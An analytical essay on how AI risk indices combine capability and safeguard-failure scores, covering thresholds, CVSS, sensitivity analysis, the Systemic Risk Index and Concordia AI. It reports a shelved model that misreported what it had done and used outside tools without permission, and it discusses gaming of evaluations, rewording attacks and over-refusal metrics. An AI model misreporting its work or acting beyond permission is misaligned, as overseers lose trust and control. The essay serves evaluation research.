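Costs like these give developers a reason to keep measured capability just below a threshold, which economists call bunching. Suppose a model has capability c = 0.70 and safeguard failure rate f = 0.30. Its developer can make it pass by cutting the failure rate to 0.10, which lowers the product from 0.21 to 0.07, or by lowering measured capability by 0.01, which lowers the product only to 0.207. The second option may not require dishonesty, only a slightly less thorough test with fewer tools or less time per task.

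Bunching would be easy to detect if companies published numerical scores, because too many models would score just below 0.70 and too few just above. When companies state thresholds in words, outsiders can't look for this pattern. A smooth rule gives developers much less reason to bunch. Under the rule with r = 0.05, lowering c from 0.70 to 0.69 raises the permitted failure rate only from 0.071 to 0.072.

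### Lines that move

A developer can also change a model's verdict by moving the threshold. If c\* rose from 0.70 to 0.95, D would pass unchanged, with its failure rate still at 0.60.

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. But Anthropic's own record of changes supports the main finding about Anthropic, since its current policy no longer commits it to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors do.

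Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* is fairly sympathetic, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company would not keep. Both arguments may be right about what Anthropic should do, but they don't make the verdicts comparable, because a pass means something different under a rule that takes competitors into account than under one that doesn't.

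Some policy changes correct a threshold rather than weaken it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and three of them changed the definition of a threshold. One way to cross the threshold for automated research is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic's staff then asked whether it would count if AI tools sped up progress dramatically but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In July Anthropic decided that this would not count, since the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. The company concedes that the idea has been hard to turn into a test.

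A company learns most about a threshold when its models are close to it, which is also when the threshold starts to constrain the company. Outsiders will therefore often struggle to tell whether a revision corrects a mistake or weakens the rule. The most useful check is probably to publish the verdict for every current model under both the old rule and the new one. If no verdict changes, the revision did little immediate harm. If a model passes only under the new rule, the company should have to explain why the old one was wrong.

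### A standard that stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less reliably honest about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

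OpenAI gave up a product that was days or weeks from release, which is how a threshold is supposed to work. With a weighted average of usefulness and honesty, better writing could have made up for more deception, and the phrase "didn't quite" suggests that the shortfall was small.

The case is weaker evidence for capability thresholds. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior, and none of the reports mention a capability level that it had crossed. Requiring it to be no worse than its predecessor prevents backsliding, but sets a low standard if the predecessor was unsafe. Because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, one shelved model can't show how OpenAI would treat the next one that narrowly fails. Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons.

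A release standard also doesn't address the risks of training a model and using it internally. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This requirement would apply earlier, when a developer has less evidence about the model but has also spent less on it.

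### A gate, then a ranking

A pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show which of the passing models is safest. To get both a verdict and a ranking, people can use a two-stage rule that first removes the models that fail a set limit and then scores the rest. For example, Lonkar advises ranking systems that read financial documents only if they have met separate limits on critical errors.

For the four invented models, the threshold rule removes D, and the product then ranks A as the safest, followed by B and C. But the two stages can contradict each other. The threshold rule excludes the model at (0.70, 0.11), although its product of 0.077 is lower than those of B and C, which pass. A buyer who trusted the final list would choose C over a model with about a third of its risk.

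Using the product at both stages, and failing every model that scores above r, removes the contradiction, but the gate then adds no information to the ranking. A separate gate seems most useful when it tests something the ranking leaves out. For example, a developer could require strong protection against theft and honest behaviour in tests before anyone calculates c × f for misuse. Neither is part of that product, and a low misuse score doesn't make up for failing on either.

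Gates can also apply to each hazard separately. Like scoring by the worst domain, this can fail a model with lower total expected harm than one that passes, so it makes sense only where too much harm in one domain is unacceptable regardless of the total.

The order of testing also matters. When a cheap capability screen comes first, as Vanschoren suggests, nobody measures f for the models it removes. B's failure rate of 0.90 would go unrecorded. If B's developer later made it more capable, its weak safeguards might go unnoticed until after release, unless the upgrade triggered a new test.

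### How software security changed its formula

People who rate software flaws have already tried both a gate and a table. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams, rates flaws from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, from 2019, combines how much damage a flaw allows with how easy it is to exploit. For flaws whose effects stay within the affected component, the formulas are

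Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality)(1 − integrity)(1 − availability)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × interaction

Score = 0 if impact is 0; otherwise impact + exploitability

The score has a maximum of 10, and FIRST rounds it up to one decimal place. Each input is a verbal rating converted to a number, so losing all confidentiality counts as 0.56 and losing some counts as 0.22. Exploitability is a product because an attacker has to overcome every obstacle. Impact works like a logical OR because any one kind of loss does damage. The last step adds exploitability and impact, unless impact is zero, in which case the score is zero.

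| Flaw | Impact | Exploitability | Score | Impact × exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to exploit, total loss | 5.9 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 22.8 |
| Very hard to exploit, total loss | 5.9 | 0.1 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| Easy to exploit, minor leak | 1.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Easy to exploit, no damage | 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |

The gate corrects only the sum's most obvious mistake, which would be to give a harmless flaw 3.9 points for being easy to exploit. A minor leak still gets all 3.9 points, and a flaw that hardly anyone could exploit ranks above it because the possible damage is large. Adding the same gate to the mean of c and f would help little. A model with c = 0 would score 0, but one with c = 0.01 and f = 0.95 would score 0.48, about the same as A.

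In version 4.0, from 2023, FIRST replaced the formula with a lookup table. It sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and asked experts to compare examples from different groups. It used their answers to rank the groups from least to most severe, then assigned scores. Flaws that do no damage still score zero. The experts did not have to accept a fixed trade-off between damage and ease of exploitation, or treat verbal ratings as quantities.

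The same method looks practical for AI models, on a much smaller scale. Four capability levels and four safeguard levels, such as GovAI's might become, give 16 combinations and 120 pairs to compare. In 84 of those pairs, one combination is at least as bad on both measures and worse on at least one, so it is clearly riskier. Experts would need to judge only the other 36, for example whether a very capable model with good safeguards is riskier than a moderately capable one with poor safeguards. They would have to do this separately for each hazard, and their answers would still be opinions, but anyone could see and dispute each one.

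Scores in a table also jump from one cell to the next. FIRST reduces these jumps by adjusting scores slightly within each group, so that a change in any rating changes the score. These adjustments are meant to be smaller than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking. In an AI table, similar adjustments would give C's developer some credit for better safeguards even when the model stayed in the same cell.

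## Testing and publishing the score

A combined score depends partly on the models and partly on choices that its makers could reasonably have made differently. Güdemann and Münnich (2023), in *Quality and Sensitivity of Composite Indicators for Sustainable Development*, point out that such choices arise at every stage, from selecting the inputs to filling in missing data, rescaling and combining. To find out how much these choices matter, analysts usually recompute the score under many combinations of them and record how much the results vary (uncertainty analysis), then find which choices cause the variation (sensitivity analysis). Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola set out this approach for composite indicators in 2005, and the OECD handbook, which they helped write, applies it to an index of countries' technological achievement.

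### Recomputing the ranking

The test starts with a list of every choice and the options somebody would defend for each. For the four invented models, a short list might have three forms (the weighted mean, the weighted geometric mean of c and f, and the weighted geometric mean of 1 − c and s), three weights on capability (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) and two scales for capability (c itself, or c² for an attack with two steps). That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions of the score. The table shows, for each pair of models, how many versions rank them in each order.

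| Pair | First is riskier | Second is riskier | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| D and C | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| D and B | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| B and A | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| A and C | 9 | 8 | 1 |

D is riskier than A and C in all 18 versions of the index, and riskier than B in almost all of them. The order of A, B and C is close to random. If only one version were published, readers could not tell which rankings hold across versions and which depend on the version chosen.

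The OECD handbook also summarizes changes across the whole ranking with the average shift in rank, which is the average number of places that models move between a reference version of the score and another version. Switching from the product to the equally weighted mean moves the four models by 0.75 places on average, which is a lot in a ranking of four. When there are too many options to list in a spreadsheet, people draw them at random thousands of times, as the auditors of the INFORM index did.

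Measurement error needs the same treatment. Suppose testers gave each model 100 hazardous tasks and made 100 attempts on its safeguards. The next table shows the approximate chance that random error in such a test would put two models in the wrong order. (A and C really tie on the mean, so either order is equally likely.)

| Pair | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 19% | 9% |
| A and C | 50% | Under 1% |
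| B and C | 27% | Under 1% |

Although noise affects a small product more than a mean, the product also spreads these models further apart, so its ranking is steadier.

Comparisons over time are less reliable. Güdemann and Münnich warn that a composite indicator may rise only because of sampling error. If A's true failure rate stayed at 0.05, a second test of 100 attempts would still record eight or more successes about one time in eight. A's product would then seem to have risen by at least 60%.

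### Finding the choice that matters most

To compare the choices, one can work out how much of the variation in a model's rank each choice explains. The standard measure, called a first-order Sobol' index, is

S = V(E[Y | X]) / V(Y)

where Y is the model's rank, X is one of the choices, E is an average and V is a variance. Take C, with rank 1 as the riskiest. Its average rank is 3.42 across the versions that use the mean, 2 across those that use the geometric mean of c and f, and 4 across those that use the geometric mean of the safety scores. The variance of those three averages is 0.705, and the variance of C's rank across all 18 versions is 0.772, so the form explains 91% of the variation.

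| Choice | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 17% | 49% | 91% |
| Weight | 55% | 32% | 1% |
| Capability scale | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| Combinations of choices | 24% | 19% | 6% |

The weight matters most for A, whose inputs are far apart, and hardly at all for C. The last row is included because choices interact, so the effect of changing the weight depends on the form. A "total effect" index adds a choice's share of these interactions to its own share, so analysts don't dismiss a choice that matters only in combination with another.

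These percentages depend on the options in the list. With weights from 0.45 to 0.55, the weight would probably look much less important, so anyone who wants to hide the effect of a choice can give it a narrow range. A list that is too broad is also misleading. For example, an index of misuse through a guarded product has no reason to include the geometric mean of the safety scores, which suits harms that need only one of the two dangers. If we also drop the mean, for the reasons against adding c to f, six versions remain. All six rank C as riskier than both A and B. Only the order of A and B is undecided, and with equal weights it depends on whether the attack has one step or two, which testers can investigate. Reasoning about how the harm happens therefore settles more here than recomputing the score does, and it seems best to do that reasoning first.

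### The Systemic Risk Index

The Systemic Risk Index, from September 2026, lets its users do some of this testing themselves. Emmerson and colleagues took 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks and sorted them into four risk categories from the EU's Code of Practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Each of the 18 models gets every item in its original form and in five altered forms. Four of these reword the request, reframe it, change its tone or ask the model to reconsider its answer. The fifth places the request in a realistic scenario with background documents and some pressure to comply.

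Results on the original test items don't count towards the score, because those items are public and may have been in the models' training data. Rewording the items makes little difference for most models, and no average changes by more than about 3.5 points. The scenarios change some scores more: DeepSeek V4 Pro drops from 69 on the reworded items to 52 in the scenarios, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rises from 87 to 93.

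The dashboard's "worst case" score averages the model's lowest score on each item, so it is less severe than its name suggests. A model that failed completely on half the items and never on the rest would get 50. The score is a good measure of the risk from an attacker who wants one particular thing and can keep rewording the request. It understates the risk from someone who will accept help with any of several attacks.

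Switching from the average to the worst case costs Claude Sonnet 5 the fewest points and Llama 3.1 8B the most, and models with the same average can differ a great deal:

| Model | Average | Worst case if failures were independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72 | 25 | 50 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72 | 27 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 20 | 36 |

The third column multiplies the average scores for the four rewordings and the scenario, treating each answer as a pass or a fail. All three models score higher than this product because their failures cluster on the same items. Llama's failures are more scattered, so someone who rewords a refused request is more likely to find a version that works.

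Besides chance, the rewording may explain some of the drop, because it sometimes changes the question. A human rater compared 96 altered items with their originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only 67% of those about manipulation did. The grading seems more reliable. Two AI models grade the answers that need judgement, and they agree with human raters about as well as the humans agree with each other.

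The index also has weights that the slider doesn't show. In the published figures, each developer's total is the plain mean of its four category scores, and each category score is the plain mean of its benchmarks. Manipulation has eleven benchmarks, while loss of control has only one, a set of forced-choice questions about whether the model wants power, resources or survival. That one benchmark makes up 25% of the total, compared with 2.3% for each manipulation benchmark. A model's answers to such questions are weak evidence of whether people could lose control of it, so 25% seems far too high.

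### What the slider does

The slider sets w in the formula that adds capability:

Score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Both inputs run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean a safer model. The combined score equals the safety score when w = 0 and measures only how little the model can do when w = 1.

Because this multiplies safety scores, a model that is bad in only one respect can score very low. An unguarded model with no capability (s = 0, c = 0) scores zero, the worst possible result, for every w below 1. At w = 0.5, a model whose safeguards never fail and whose capability is 53, the highest value in September 2026, scores 69.

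The capability input, c, also has problems. It comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and covers general ability at office work, coding and science. Five per cent of that index rewards models for not making things up. Another 5% comes from a test of business tasks in which a model scores zero on a task if it breaches any guardrail. A model that becomes more honest or more careful therefore gets a higher c, which counts against it in the Systemic Risk Index.

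The capability scale also changes between versions of the index. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but 51 on the September version, which has harder tests. The dashboard uses the September version. The lower score raised the model's value of 100 − c from 37 to 49. At w = 0.5, that alone would raise its safety rating by 15%.

Real data from three of the dashboard's models show how much the form matters. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs Grok 4.3* gives capability scores of 61 and 38 on the August scale, and its *Grok 4.3 vs Mistral Small 4* gives 38 and 20, apparently on the same scale. The table combines these capability scores with the dashboard's safety scores, converted to failure rates.

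| Model | c | f, worst case | Mean | Product | f, average | Mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.61 | 0.347 | 0.478 | 0.211 | 0.163 | 0.387 | 0.099 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.38 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.145 | 0.187 | 0.283 | 0.071 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.20 | 0.838 | 0.519 | 0.168 | 0.552 | 0.376 | 0.110 |

Grok 4.3 has the lowest risk in all four columns of results, but the order of the other two models depends on both the failure rate used and the way the measurements are combined. With worst-case failure rates, Mistral Small 4 is the riskiest under the mean and GPT-5.6 Sol is the riskiest under the product. With average failure rates, Sol is the riskiest under the mean and Mistral under the product. Switching from worst case to average lowers Mistral's failure rate by 0.29 and Sol's by 0.18, so the mean falls more for Mistral. But it lowers Sol's rate by 53% and Mistral's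 by 34%, so the product falls more for Sol. Someone who tested one choice at a time could easily miss this interaction.

The slider changes the order too. With the same August capability scores and worst-case safety scores, Sol ranks as the safest of the three at w = 0. Grok ranks as safer than Sol once w reaches about 0.10. Mistral fails on most of the items, yet it ranks as safer than Sol from w = 0.66 and safer than Grok from 0.84. These figures show how sensitive the ranking is to w, but they are poor evidence of which model is the most dangerous, because c measures general ability and f includes things like answers to the questionnaire about power.

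Some models rank in the same order under every formula. On the September scale, Artificial Analysis gives Sol a capability of 47 and the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro 36. DeepSeek's worst-case failure rate is 0.69, twice Sol's, and its risk score is higher under the mean, the product, the minimum and the maximum.

### Concordia AI's three numbers

Concordia AI publishes separate Capability and Safety Scores next to its Risk Index, but the summary of its first report gives no formula for the index. This makes the reported rises of 17% to 50% in a year hard to interpret. If C's capability rose from 0.50 to 0.60 and its failure rate stayed the same, the product of the two would rise by 20% and their mean by about 11%.

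Those rises are also in the highest Risk Index that any model had reached so far, which can never fall and can rise even if most developers are improving. In the first report, the GPT and Claude families stayed low, and DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then declined in three of the four domains. But Grok's index rose sharply for loss of control, and Hunyuan's did for biological risks. A running maximum is useful for knowing how bad the worst available model is, but a median would be better for tracking the direction of the industry.

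The separate scores are more informative. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. The best result on one test of exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 in a year, and the best on a test of cyberattack knowledge rose from 68.9 to 88.0. Only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the requests in one set of harmful biology requests, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Readers can check figures like these against other tests, but they can't check an index whose formula they don't know.

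Changes have come faster since the first report. In a May 2026 headline, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safeguards against loss of control stagnated. A single total across domains would have hidden this difference. Version 2.0 of the platform followed on 19 July, and the headline about indices rising "severalfold" appeared on 12 August. Either more capable models or a new scale could explain a rise that large. The simplest way to separate the two effects is to score the same old models on both versions.

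### Publishing both numbers and no total

Concordia AI also reports a Risk Pareto Frontier, the set of models for which no other model has both a higher Capability Score and a lower Safety Score. Most models on it in 2025 were reasoning models.

It is based on dominance. One model dominates another in risk if it is at least as bad on both measures and worse on at least one. D dominates A, which is equally capable but has stronger safeguards, and C, which is less capable and has stronger safeguards. In the other four pairs, neither model dominates. D and A, and D and C, are also the only pairs that kept the same order in all 18 versions. Their order could not change, because any score that rises with both c and f must rank a dominant model as riskier.

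Publishing the capability and safeguard scores separately therefore lets readers make exactly the comparisons on which all such formulas agree, and nobody has to justify how the two are weighted.

The drawback is that many pairs of models can't be ranked. If two measurements are unrelated, as capability and robustness roughly are, one model dominates the other in about half of all pairs. That share falls to a quarter with three unrelated measurements and about 3% with six, so an index that publishes many numbers without a total can rank very few pairs. Among GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.3 and Mistral Small 4, for example, no model dominates another.

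The frontier can also include models that are not very dangerous, although it is easy to misread as a list of the most dangerous ones. B is on it alongside D because no other model has weaker safeguards, even though B can hardly do any harm. If the two measurements were unrelated, three or four of 18 models would be on the frontier on average, and some could be there for the same reason as B.

Decision-makers will combine the capability and safeguard scores anyway, probably by averaging them in their heads, so it seems better to publish both scores and a total with a stated purpose, as Concordia AI does, and to add the formula. If one model is riskier than another on one measure and no safer on the other, the publisher can say plainly that it is riskier overall. Otherwise, the ranking depends on how the formula combines the scores, and the publisher should say so.

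### How each form invites gaming

Once a score matters to customers or regulators, developers have a reason to look for the easiest way to improve it, which depends on how the score combines its measurements.

When a score is a sum, the easiest way to raise it is usually to improve the test with the most weight for the work required. In the Systemic Risk Index that is the questionnaire about power, on which Meta scores 32.5. Training its models to always give the approved answer would raise Meta's total from about 34 to 51, level with Google's, even if the models helped with cyberattacks as much as before.

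Testing with new attacks matters more when the score is a product than when it is a mean, because a developer can sharply lower a product by fixing the last few recorded failures. Five of the testers' 100 attacks on A succeeded. If its developer blocked three of those exact attacks, the product would drop by 60%, from 0.045 to 0.018, while the mean would drop by only 0.015. If an attacker could get through again by changing a few words, almost none of that improvement would be real.

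Every form of the score that counts capability as danger gives developers a reason to make a model look weak. When the score multiplies capability by failure rate, halving D's measured capability lowers it as much as halving D's failure rate, and a less thorough test may be enough to halve measured capability. Even an honest tester has to decide which result represents a model's capability, since Artificial Analysis reports results for GPT-6 Astra at five levels of reasoning effort. A risk score should use the highest that attackers could use. Developers are also tempted to leave out a domain when the score takes a minimum or maximum across domains, and to keep measured capability just below the line when it uses a threshold.

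No form of the score penalises a model for refusing everything, so Emmerson and colleagues also ask legitimate security questions that a model ought to answer. In the worst-case view, Anthropic's models score 54.6 on these questions and Mistral's score 98.8, and the ranking is almost the reverse of the safety ranking. The dashboard shows these scores but leaves them out of the total. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that measures the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This index is more useful to a buyer, but it measures more than risk.

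A company's score also depends on which of its models are in the index. Anthropic's 73.5 comes from Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of its more capable Opus or Fable models are among the 18 models included. Testing costs money, so gaps like this can arise without a bad motive. But if developers could choose which models to submit, they would have good reason to submit those with the strongest safeguards.

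Keeping test items private makes it harder to train for the test. Gray Swan does this, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private test sets more weight in September for this reason. But outsiders can't check private items. Emmerson and colleagues instead publish their code and data so that anyone can rerun the index. One compromise is to publish private items once the testers retire them.

### What to publish beside the score

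Readers seem to understand what a score means more easily than what it leaves out. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to answer a questionnaire after exploring their dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent. Twelve agreed that the dashboard makes clear that one total is not enough to call a company safe. The sample was small and people judged their own understanding, so the true figures could well be worse. The main limits should appear next to the score, because a link to a methods page is probably not enough.

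For model A, the whole entry could fit in a short table:

| Item | Entry for A |
|---|---|
| What the score estimates | Chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards and yields a dangerous answer; higher is riskier |
| Capability (c) | 0.90, from 90 of 100 tasks; 95% interval 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Safeguard failure rate (f) | 0.05, from 5 of 100 attempts; 95% interval 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Score (c × f) | 0.045, roughly 0.02 to 0.10 |
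| Same data, other forms | Mean 0.475; maximum 0.90 |
| Rank among the four models | Safest; between second riskiest and safest in 18 versions |
| Not covered | Theft of the model, repeated attempts, the number of attackers |

The entry should also give the date, the exact version of the model, the tools and reasoning effort in each test, and the version of the test set. Publishers should include the score's interval, even if they fear that its width makes the index look weak. Without it, readers would take a change from 0.045 to 0.06 as bad news when it is well within the range of chance.

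Every number should be published with a statement of whether a high value is good or bad, because this gets confused in practice. The Systemic Risk Index includes questions on hazardous weapons knowledge and describes a high score on them as "the worrying one". But the dashboard gives every developer a failing grade for scores below 10, which makes sense only if a low score is the worrying one.

Missing results need their own label, because filling a blank with a zero or an average can move a model several places in the ranking. This problem comes up whenever a test changes version. *aa intelligence index* (Raschka, 2026) shows scores for a gallery of 110 AI models on two versions of the Artificial Analysis index, and in late October only 15 of them had a total on the newer version. The gallery lists missing scores last in either ranking, marks a category as not available if any of its inputs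 is missing, and keeps a reported zero as a zero. A risk index could treat missing inputs the same way, but it should leave models without a total out of the ranking, since readers would take last place as a judgment of their safety.
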